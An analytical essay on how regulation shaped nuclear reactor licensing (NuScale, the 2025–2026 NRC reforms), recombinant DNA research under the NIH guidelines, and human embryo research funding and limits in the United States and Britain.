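The best-known figures on the cost of licensing a new design come from NuScale Power, a company that grew out of government-funded research at Oregon State University. Its reactor is small enough to build in a factory and is cooled by natural circulation, without pumps. NuScale says it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour to have the design certified, so that later customers would not have to reopen the same safety questions. The application ran to 12,000 pages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff completed their technical review in August 2020, after just under 42 months, and the commission formally certified the design in January 2023.

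Much of the $500 million paid for work that any reactor company would have to do, although critics of regulation sometimes present it as the cost of regulatory approval. Even without a regulator, engineers would have to calculate how the core behaves, whether the vessel can withstand the pressure and how heat escapes when the power fails, because no sensible customer would buy the plant otherwise. NuScale tested its cooling system on an electrically heated model at one-third scale, a kind of experiment that the old commission had been slow to fund. Under the OECD manual's definition, testing whether a new cooling method works is research, even if a regulator will read the results.

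NuScale's total does not separate this engineering from compliance work, so no one outside the company can say how much it would have saved under lighter rules. Two million hours for 12,000 pages is about 167 hours a page, or a month of one person's time. Writing a page takes far less time than that, which suggests that most of the effort went into the analysis and testing behind the application. Some of that analysis would have been unnecessary without a regulator, such as repeating calculations in an approved format or answering questions about events that the designers considered impossible.

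The public paid for part of it. In 2014 the Department of Energy agreed to contribute up to $217 million over five years to develop and license the design, on condition that the company matched it. If all of that had gone into the $500 million, taxpayers would have covered about 43 percent. The award also supported engineering, so $217 million is the most this grant could have put into licensing. The department's later support for NuScale and other small reactors brought its spending on their design, licensing and siting to more than $600 million, again without a clear division between research and compliance work. A good part of the public money that went into licensing paid for research into how the reactor behaves.

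The certification cost is at least partly a fixed compliance cost, so the cost per plant falls as the company sells more plants. NuScale's first planned plant, in Idaho, had an estimated cost of $9.3 billion by early 2023. The $500 million certification cost is about 5 percent of that, or about half a percent if spread over ten such plants. The utilities behind the project cancelled it in November 2023 after the expected price of its electricity had risen sharply, and cheaper licensing would not have saved it.

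Licensing did penalise NuScale for changing its design. The certified reactor produced 50 megawatts, but by the time the commission approved it, the company wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version, which needed a further approval that came in May 2025. A system that makes each improvement expensive encourages companies to keep an approved design even if they know how to make a better one. Collingridge wanted technologies to be easy to correct, and this is a good reason to worry about heavy approval procedures, whether or not the rules themselves are too strict.

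### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations. The order set an 18-month deadline for deciding on an application to build and operate a new reactor. It called for standard procedures for approving small reactors in large numbers, limits on the fees the commission charges applicants, and a smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. It also directed the commission to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

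Supporters say that the commission has acted as if delays cost nothing and every reduction in risk is worthwhile. Deadlines and predictable fees would help investors judge a project, and a standard procedure would let a company build fifty identical reactors without having to argue for each one separately. The approach especially suits factory-built reactors, because their economics depend on every unit being the same.

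Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, reply that the order weakens the independence Congress meant the commission to have. They have a fair argument, because the Atomic Energy Commission also had to weigh the benefits of nuclear power while judging its safety. It was under pressure to issue licences quickly, and it published its cooling rules before its own experts had finished their work. The order also reduces the role of the advisory committee that had asked for the missing research. An 18-month limit is easier to defend for a copy of an approved reactor than for a design whose behaviour nobody has yet measured.

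The order also told the commission to reconsider how it regulates low doses of radiation, and a proposal followed to drop the principle that doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable". The existing legal limit for members of the public is 100 millirem a year, about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources. The principle also requires plants to keep doses below the limit wherever that is reasonable, taking cost into account. Without it, plants would only have to meet the limit.

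The underlying disagreement is about the effects of small doses of radiation. Regulators have long assumed that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. The Breakthrough Institute cites official figures that the Three Mile Island accident exposed about 2 million people to an average of 2 millirem each. If one fatal cancer results from every 2 million millirem of combined dose, a commonly used estimate, the accident would eventually cause about two deaths. About 400,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect two more.

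Supporters of the change conclude that the industry is spending money to prevent deaths that might not occur anyway. Opponents answer that an effect can be real without being detectable, and that the word "reasonably" already lets a plant refuse precautions that cost too much. They also point out that no good evidence establishes a safe threshold.

The change probably would not make new reactors much cheaper. The principle mainly governs routine exposure, such as workers' doses during maintenance and the small releases from a plant in normal operation. Thick containment walls and spare cooling systems exist to prevent or contain a meltdown, in which doses could be very large. Nordhaus argues, however, that fear of low doses has shaped the whole design of reactors. A commission that took low doses less seriously might eventually relax its accident rules as well, but that would be a separate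 decision with more at stake.

In October 2026 the commission issued a final rule on reusing demonstration data, the reform that affects research money most directly. The executive order had asked for a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested, with the commission reviewing only the risks that commercial use would add. Evidence from a publicly funded demonstration can now count towards a commercial licence. This could matter more to a small company than a cut in fees, because the company may not have to pay to repeat the tests. It also makes public spending on demonstrations more valuable, since each experiment serves as both research and licensing evidence.

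The new rule has two weaknesses. The commission would rely on evidence from the Department of Energy, which has an interest in the result because it promotes nuclear power and sponsors the demonstrations it authorises. A demonstration may also be smaller than the commercial plant or run for only a few months, so its results may not apply to that plant. In the 1960s utilities ordered 1,100-megawatt reactors based on experience with plants a quarter of that size, and the cooling tests failed later. The new rule will save money safely if the commission's staff can still ask for another experiment when a commercial design differs from the one tested.

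## Recombinant DNA: guidelines written before the industry existed

Biologists asked for rules on recombinant DNA before it had harmed anyone and before any company had a product to sell, whereas utilities were already building reactors when the government tested emergency cooling. To make recombinant DNA, a scientist uses an enzyme to cut a gene out of one organism's DNA and joins it to a small loop of DNA from a bacterium. The scientist then puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides and may make the protein that the gene encodes.

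### From a pause to federal guidelines

Researchers first reported the recombinant DNA technique in 1972. Some of them feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, chiefly those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or join the DNA of animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines and oversee experiments on the hazards.

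In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how lawyers on the last evening described what a court might do to a laboratory whose organisms injured someone. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research, which made the scientists more eager to agree on their own rules. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the full statement, including Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, who protested that he had not seen the wording.

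A new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued its own, stricter guidelines in the summer of 1976.

Commercial interest in the technique predated the industry. The historian Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, four months after Cohen and his collaborator Herbert Boyer had signed the letter calling for a pause. Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH's director released the guidelines.

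### Matching containment to assumed risk

For each type of experiment, the guidelines set a level of physical containment, to keep organisms inside the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, to make sure they would die if they escaped. Talbot, an NIH official, explains both scales in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Physical containment ran from P1, the ordinary practice of a hospital laboratory, to P4, in which scientists worked through gloves attached to airtight cabinets. The lowest biological level, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. EK2 and EK3 required weakened forms of K-12, such as strains that needed nutrients rarely found in nature or would be killed by sunlight and bile. NIH had to approve evidence of how poorly a strain survived before anyone could use it at these levels.

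The scientists ranked experiments largely by guesswork. They were especially wary of mammal DNA because it seemed most likely to contain viruses that could infect people. According to Time's 1977 report *Doomsday*, P1 was enough for putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli*, but work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells needed P4. NIH banned some experiments altogether, along with any deliberate release of the organisms into the environment.

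A calculation in the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) shows how little anyone knew about the risks. For an imaginary low-risk experiment, it put the chance of a bacterium escaping at 1 in 100, of surviving outside at 1 in 10,000 and of establishing itself there at 1 in a million, for a combined chance of one in a trillion. NIH had no figures for the remaining steps, such as whether the bacterium would make enough of a harmful protein to hurt anyone, so it treated them as certain. A litre of bacterial culture can contain about a trillion cells, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance per bacterium did not rule out one establishing itself outside, and whether the experiment was dangerous depended on the steps that nobody had measured.

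The guidelines did not have the force of law and applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and together the agencies funded most of the field. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001), that scientists complied because they could otherwise lose their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his access to new ones for three years. NIH could not use funding to make private companies comply, although Stanford said it would require firms that licensed its patent to follow the guidelines.

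### What containment cost

NIH's 1976 statement also estimated what laboratories would have to spend.

| Level | Main requirements | Estimated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary microbiological practice | Not significant |
| P2 | Safety cabinet for work that creates airborne droplets; steriliser for waste | Little, since most laboratories already had both |
| P3 | All work in safety cabinets; inward air flow; restricted access | $5,000 per cabinet, one for every three workers; about $200 per square foot for new ventilation |
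| P4 | Airtight glove boxes in a sealed building with air locks, changing rooms and waste treatment | About $750,000 for two rooms of 10 by 20 feet |

On these figures, a group of six working at P3 in 500 square feet of an older building would need $10,000 for cabinets and $100,000 for ventilation. A P4 laboratory cost $1,875 per square foot. These were fixed compliance costs, and NIH admitted that ventilation costs might keep some institutions out of P3 work. Fewer than 30 sites in the country could potentially meet the P4 standard. NIH counted this shortage as a safety benefit because it would limit the number of high-risk experiments.

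A few shared P3 laboratories would have cost less than one at every university. NIH considered the idea but noted that shared laboratories would be hard to schedule and that competition for space might favour established scientists. Even so, the Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had spent a year using the P3 laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) while it waited for Harvard to finish its own.

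Spending on biological containment was more useful than spending on ventilation because it also paid for safety research. No known bacterium met all of NIH's requirements, so to comply, scientists had to create weakened strains and study how long they survived. Once NIH had certified a strain, other laboratories could use it without repeating the work.

### The polyoma tests and the relaxation of the rules

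Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in July 1975, later wrote that the Asilomar rules had "hobbled" efforts to find out the actual risks. Scientists could not do the experiments most likely to reveal a danger, or could do them only in a P4 laboratory.

NIH's best-known attempt to measure the hazard used polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice. Researchers would put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* and see whether the bacteria could infect mice. In 1977 NIH was preparing two P4 facilities for such work, one in a trailer at its headquarters and the other in a former germ-warfare laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. *Time* reported that worst-case experiments would start in the trailer that summer.

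On 31 May 1977, a child living near Fort Detrick sued to stop the polyoma experiment there. NIH agreed to wait for its environmental review, which it finished in November. In *Mack v. Califano* (1978), Judge Smith then refused to block the experiment, finding that the bacteria were unlikely to escape and would not survive if they did. Precautions and public fear surrounding the research had delayed an experiment that would test whether they were justified.

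The bacteria did not infect the mice. A related study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), tested the viral DNA on its own. When injected into mice, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the complete virus at starting an infection, and mice that ate it did not become infected. For this virus at least, carrying the genes in a bacterium looked much less dangerous than handling the virus itself.

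These results appeared in March 1979, three months after NIH had first substantially relaxed the guidelines, so they cannot have been the main reason for that decision. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 had more influence. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The December 1978 revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. Further changes through August 1982 exempted many more and removed the need for advance approval in many cases. Talbot says that NIH's risk experiments provided some of the scientific support for the changes.

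Some scientists thought NIH was moving too fast. In NIH-funded studies, weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than predicted, and *E. coli* lasted longer than expected in sewage plants and on laboratory benches. These findings undermined the assumption that escaped bacteria would quickly die, though they did not show that the bacteria could make anyone ill. Nobody had tested whether the weakened strains could pass genes to the main bacteria of the human gut, which live without oxygen. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

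Talbot lists the workshops, research plans and experiments but gives no total cost. The polyoma tests needed the most expensive type of laboratory, although NIH could use the same space for other work.

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, NIH both promoted and regulated a technology, but it was more willing to pay for hazard tests. This was probably because its researchers already had to follow strict rules, so reassuring results would save them money and time. Reactor manufacturers had no such incentive, as the model by Figueroa and colleagues would predict.

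### The race to make human insulin

In the mid-1970s people with diabetes depended on insulin from pigs and cows. The drug company Eli Lilly was the main American producer. According to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*, Lilly signed contracts with several competing institutions to make insulin with engineered bacteria. The competitors included Gilbert's group at Harvard, Howard Goodman's at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Genentech.

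The university groups wanted to copy the natural gene, but the guidelines required a P4 laboratory for experiments with the human gene, so the groups began with rats. In early 1977 a researcher in Goodman's laboratory cloned rat insulin DNA using a loop of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the group learned of the breach on 4 February but kept studying the clones before eventually destroying them. Gilbert's group produced a bacterium that made a form of rat insulin in July 1978, and the group took some of its cloning work to a P4 laboratory in Britain.

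Boyer had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. Genentech instead hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build the gene from chemicals. The rules for human DNA were strict because unknown fragments, such as hidden virus genes, might come with it. That concern did not apply to a gene assembled by a chemist, who knows its whole sequence. Riggs later recalled that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

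The team first made somatostatin, a hormone smaller than insulin, and announced its success in December 1977. Genentech announced human insulin on 6 September 1978, while the original 1976 guidelines were still in force.

Genentech's early finances made this route attractive. The venture capital firm Kleiner-Perkins had put in $100,000, and a new P4 laboratory would have cost $750,000. Genentech still had to follow the rules despite its private funding, because it spent the money in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, which depended on federal grants. Private money and a synthetic gene together let the company pursue the human hormone without waiting for P4 space.

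Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. That is plausible, but chemical synthesis had other advantages. Human insulin has only 51 amino acids, each encoded by three DNA bases, so its gene was short enough to build with the methods of the time. A synthetic gene also avoided the interruptions in the natural genes of higher organisms, which bacteria cannot process, though there were other ways round this. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) offers another explanation, which is that Genentech needed a product, whereas the academic groups also wanted to learn how the natural gene worked.

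The guidelines clearly influenced the method and probably helped a private company overtake publicly funded laboratories. The case that they stopped anyone from making human insulin is much weaker.

### Cambridge's pause and its ordinance

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council adopted their report in February 1977.

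Cambridge later became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres. People sometimes give the ordinance part of the credit, arguing that companies could safely invest there because the city had already debated and settled its rules.

The early evidence offers little support for this claim. Gilbert, who worked in Cambridge, helped found Biogen in 1978, the year after the ordinance passed. Yet Time described Biogen in 1981 as a Geneva firm. It opened laboratories in Cambridge soon afterwards, but if legal certainty had been decisive, one might have expected it to start there.

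Other places made the NIH guidelines mandatory, including Princeton in New Jersey, Amherst in Massachusetts, and Berkeley and Emeryville in California. Berkeley had an early biotechnology company, Cetus, but Amherst never became a comparable centre. Genentech settled in South San Francisco, which Talbot does not list among the places with such a rule. Companies seem to have followed scientists and investors more than ordinances. A better test would compare Cambridge with neighbouring cities that were equally close to Harvard and MIT but had no settled rules. Cambridge's history does show that a local safety rule need not drive an industry away.

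### The critics' case

Critics can point first to the lost time. The voluntary pause lasted seven months, and Cambridge's halt added six more for the laboratories it covered. After that, scientists had to wait for P3 laboratories and certified strains. NIH conceded in 1976 that its guidelines would delay the benefits of the research. Walters, who served on the NIH committee and admired its work, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set the field back by two or three years at most, but even two years is a substantial delay for medical research. The newsletter writer Trevor Klee finds it hard, looking back, to understand what everyone was afraid of, and stresses how much better human insulin was than animal insulin.

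Walters replies that scientists in 1973 or 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the danger. They knew that researchers had caught infections in laboratories before, and they faced an unusually clear case of the Collingridge dilemma, because the technique was easy to control but almost impossible to assess. These are better reasons for starting cautiously than for keeping the same rules until the end of 1978, eighteen months after the Falmouth workshop.

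Some work also moved abroad, including Gilbert's. His group went to another P4 laboratory, which suggests that it was looking for space rather than looser rules. One group's move is not enough to show that the United States lost research overall.

The precedent the guidelines set may have mattered more than the delay they caused. They singled out organisms for the technique used to make them, regardless of what the organisms did. A bacterium with a harmless added gene needed special permission, even though a dangerous natural one fell under ordinary laboratory rules. NIH loosened the containment requirements within a few years, but in 1990 it still used its 1976 definition of recombinant DNA. The idea that genetic modification is a special hazard carried over into later rules for modified plants, where it cost developers far more.

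### Why guidelines were easier to loosen than a law

In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and a federal committee recommended a law to extend the NIH guidelines to private industry. More than 100 witnesses testified, but the bills' supporters disagreed over the details, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. By that autumn some of the scientists who had called for the pause were saying they had overestimated the danger. A law passed early in the year would have made the assumptions of 1976 binding while experts were abandoning them.

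NIH had foreseen this problem. In its 1976 statement, it acknowledged that a law would cover everyone uniformly, but warned that one would take a long time to pass and would be hard to change as knowledge improved.

The first guidelines were also hard to change because they included no clear procedure for revision. Walters thinks this omission did more damage than their initial strictness. NIH's committee began drafting changes in spring 1977, and the process took until December 1978. The proposal filled 136 pages of the government's official journal, and NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people before holding a public hearing. Walters adds that pressure from Congress and the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH may have slowed the work.

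The 1978 version made the guidelines much easier to change. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting of its committee. The committee voted, and a single official made the final decision. Talbot lists thirteen sets of changes between April 1979 and August 1982. If a statute had set the containment levels, each set of changes would have needed a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. Congress could have avoided this by letting an agency set the levels, so the guidelines' advantage over a statute depends on what the statute would have said.

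The rules still did not bind companies, but many followed them voluntarily. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH. Firms also asked NIH for permission to grow more than 10 litres of engineered bacteria at a time, including to produce insulin. NIH's approval gave them some protection against public alarm and perhaps against lawsuits. The guidelines did not deter investors, and in 1981 Cetus planned to raise about $130 million by selling shares. Patents and the success with insulin probably mattered more to investors than the guidelines did.

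The flexible system gave a lot of power to the people running it, many of whom worked in the field they were regulating. To reduce this conflict of interest, NIH enlarged its committee to 25 voting members in 1978 and reserved at least six places for people with expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes and the environment. NIH could also have used the new procedure to tighten its rules within months if a laboratory worker had fallen ill from a recombinant organism.

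## Human embryo research: public money in Britain and the United States

NIH could revise its recombinant DNA guidelines because it had a committee that met, voted and answered proposals. American rules on research into in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, relied on a board that lasted only about two years. Once the board was gone, the federal government could no longer legally fund the research. Britain licensed embryo research, and its public funders could support it.

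The rules in both countries were mainly about the ethics of creating, studying and destroying human embryos, and people argued much less over whether the research might injure anyone. The comparison is still useful for understanding safety rules, because expert committees in the two countries gave similar advice and the governments responded very differently.

### How a review requirement stopped federal funding

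In 1975 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, NIH's parent department, issued a regulation on IVF research. The department could not fund a proposal until an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it and advised on whether it was ethically acceptable. The advice was not binding, so the department could in principle have funded a project that the board disliked, but it could fund nothing if the board gave no advice.

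The United States had no board to review IVF research proposals until 1978. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that the government had made no new IVF grants since August 1975, and that experiments had almost stopped for lack of money. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978.

The Ethics Advisory Board had thirteen members. The National Academies' *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards* lists a lawyer as chairman and, among others, several physicians, a philosopher and a Catholic theologian. In May 1979, after hearings around the country, the board concluded that IVF research was ethically acceptable, meaning defensible but still controversial, according to Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board Panel Tests Test Tube Baby*. The board also considered the physical risks of the procedures and liability for injuries.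 According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, one of the board's conditions was that scientists keep no embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

The department did not act on this advice. The board's charter lapsed in 1980 and the board was not replaced, but the regulation stayed in force, so every IVF proposal still needed advice from a board that no longer existed. *Past Commissions*, an archived list of American bioethics bodies, dates a 15-year moratorium on embryo research from these events, although Congress had never voted for one. The gap probably lasted so long because appointing a new board would have reopened a question close to the abortion debate, which a health secretary could avoid by doing nothing.

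The same thing could happen under a safety rule that requires prior review. A legislature could guard against it by setting a deadline after which the funder may decide without the reviewers. For an experiment that might cause an epidemic, it would be safer to withhold funding until the experiment has been reviewed, and to name a second body to do the review.

Congress removed the review requirement in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. The following year, a panel appointed by NIH supported embryo research within the 14-day limit. President Clinton accepted some federal funding but refused to let NIH pay for creating embryos solely for research (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*). In January 1996, before NIH had funded any of this work, Congress attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment, named after two Republican representatives, to a spending law. It barred federal money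 for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. The ban continues only if Congress renews it each year, and Congress has always done so.

### Private clinics outside the rule

These rules did not apply to private money. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981 after treatment at a clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, and patients' fees then funded the industry's growth. In 1992 Congress required clinics to report their success rates, but it did not set up a national authority to license them or to approve their research.

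The government could not threaten to withdraw grants, as it had with recombinant DNA, because it paid for no IVF research. In 2001 the Norfolk clinic announced that it had created embryos specifically to extract stem cells from them, which Clinton had refused to fund. This was legal because the clinic had used private money.

The lack of federal funding also hurt patients. A National Academies report said it was partly responsible for gaps in basic reproductive biology that were holding back IVF treatment. Clinics had a commercial reason to improve their success rates, but less reason to pay for basic studies of why most early embryos fail, since their competitors could use the answers too.

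### The 2001 stem-cell restriction

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them destroyed the embryo, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The Clinton administration's lawyers then decided that Dickey-Wicker did not cover research on cells that someone else had extracted with private funds. NIH invited grant applications in 2000 but had not funded any before George W. Bush became president and put them on hold.

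In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. Federal money could pay for research on existing stem-cell lines (self-renewing cultures), but not for making or studying new ones. These limits did not apply to states or private donors. The policy allowed the first federal grants for research on these cells, but many scientists saw it as a restriction because they had expected more.

Only 17 eligible lines were available by 2004, according to Relias Media's *Federal ethics council releases report on ART*, and mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines. A scientist who wanted to use newer lines had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because this took so much time and money.

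Furman and colleagues measured the effect by counting how many times a year American and foreign scientists cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which they identified from an NIH report of June 2001. They assumed that anyone building on the early discoveries would cite at least one of these papers. For comparison they used 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Like human embryonic stem cells, RNA interference was an exciting 1998 discovery pioneered in the United States, but the stem-cell policy did not affect it.

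This example uses invented numbers to show how the comparison works. If American citations of the stem-cell papers rise from 100 to 180 a year while foreign citations rise from 100 to 300, American citations have grown by a factor of 1.8 and foreign ones by a factor of 3, a ratio of 0.6. Some of that gap might only reflect the growth of science abroad. If the same ratio for RNA interference is 0.9, American stem-cell research is at 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 67 percent, of its expected level. The statistical model makes this comparison for all the papers at once and also adjusts for each paper's age and overall popularity.

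| Period | American stem-cell research compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51 percent lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59 percent lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29 percent lower |

The low point came in 2003, at 40 percent of the expected level. By 2007 the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

Over the whole period, output fell by about 33 percent at the 25 leading American universities and by about 46 percent at other institutions. The leading universities almost fully recovered after 2003, but the others had not recovered by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped only in 2001. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, whereas the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells nationwide in 2005. Harvard could afford the fixed compliance cost of the second laboratory.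 State governments also promised money, but they made their first research grants in December 2005, too late to have started the recovery.

This is a much better test than a simple before-and-after count, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year from start to publication, so most papers published in 2001 must have been under way before Bush announced the policy in August. They attribute that year's fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but even that left little time for output to halve. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also increasing their support for the field, and the method cannot separate an American decline from a surge abroad.

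A second comparison, with research on animal and adult stem cells, also suggests caution, because it shows a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to the other kinds. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison group and made the shortfall look larger. The smaller shortfall might mean that the policy hurt related stem-cell research too, or that American stem-cell research was losing ground for other reasons. There is strong evidence of a temporary setback in 2002 and 2003, but weaker evidence of a 40 percent loss over six years.

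### Britain's licensing system

Public money for IVF was also scarce in Britain before the field was regulated. In 1971 the Medical Research Council, the main public funder, refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who went on to produce the first IVF baby with private support.

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes a debate in which some people opposed all embryo research and others wanted to allow it for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive. In its 1984 report the committee recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, licensed by a statutory authority. At about day 15 the embryo forms the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body. Before then it can still split into twins, so the committee could argue that it was not yet a single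 individual.

Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which approved projects and inspected clinics but had no legal powers. That February the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a former minister, that would have banned all embryo research. Its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. Scientists therefore had good reason to fear a later ban and to obey the Authority.

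In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license clinics and each research project. The Act made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or after the primitive streak appeared if that came sooner.

### Did the 14-day limit protect research?

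Many British scientists and ethicists believe that the 1990 Act helped embryo research. 许 (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, reports that the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge called the Act extremely valuable for responsible embryo research. Sarah Devaney, who led a recent review of the limit on culturing human embryos, credited it with a "huge" contribution to public trust.

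The 14-day limit alone cannot explain the change in Parliament. Warnock's committee had already proposed it when the Commons backed Powell's bill, and the American board had proposed it in 1979, but no federal funding followed. Between the two British votes, the voluntary authority showed that it could supervise the work, and scientists and patients campaigned for it. Days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease. The length of the limit probably mattered less than having a working body that could approve projects, which Britain had and the United States had lacked since 1980.

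The system gave controversial research a legal route. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing* recounts that Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to the HFEA in 2015 to edit genes in human embryos. She received a licence early the next year. But Furman and colleagues say that the countries with permissive stem-cell policies, including Britain, spent much less on this research than the United States did. The Act removed a legal risk for public funders and left them to decide how much to spend.

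The limit also barely restricted scientists at first. In the Science Media Centre's expert reaction to an independent ethics body's report recommending an extension of the limit, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, notes that nobody in 1990 could keep an embryo alive for more than a few days. She suggests that the rule may have been only a symbol of what the public would accept.

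That changed in 2016, when an American and a British team grew embryos for nearly two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that both stopped by day 14, the British team to obey the law and the American team to respect an international norm. Scientists now say that the limit prevents them from studying the period from day 14 to day 28, when the early brain and spinal cord form and many birth defects begin. From about day 28, they can study tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, says that the limit even discourages projects that would end just before day 14.

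The HFEA has changed its position as the science has advanced. Its *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022) called clarity one of the great virtues of the embryo research limit and warned about the practical difficulties of judging each project separately. Two years later, the HFEA recommended allowing individual projects to apply for a limit of up to 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

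On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. The two extra days would help scientists see the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finish closing. Scientists would have to justify a time limit for each project going beyond day 14, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

Smajdor objects that the case for extending the limit depends on benefits promised by the scientists who stand to gain from the extension, and that earlier promises about stem-cell cures now look exaggerated. Ben Hurlbut, an American bioethicist, argues that useful discoveries would not by themselves justify removing a moral boundary. Both have a point, but the same reasoning applies to keeping the limit at 14 days, since that choice partly reflected what was technically possible at the time.

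The limit is still 14 days. Only Parliament can change it, and the government has said only that it is considering various reforms to fertility law. Unlike NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, the British limit has not changed in 36 years. This has prevented some experiments, but a limit that officials could have changed whenever scientists asked would have reassured fewer people in 1990.

The Act's definitions are also causing difficulties, because scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos but fall outside the British rules. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that treating them as embryos could deter research, since a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted such work in Australia. It wants Parliament to define them separately, ban anyone from implanting them in a womb, and let the regulator test lighter rules for the rest.

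### Where safety rules differ

Experiments can show that a physical hazard is smaller than people feared, as the polyoma tests did for one tumour virus, but they cannot settle how much moral protection a two-week-old embryo deserves. Regulators can therefore specify in advance what evidence would lead them to loosen or tighten a safety rule, whereas an ethical limit changes mainly when opinion does. A safety limit also has to restrict something to prevent harm. The 14-day limit could win public trust without stopping any experiment that anyone was able to do, but a ban on reactors too large for anyone to build yet would not have made existing reactors safer.

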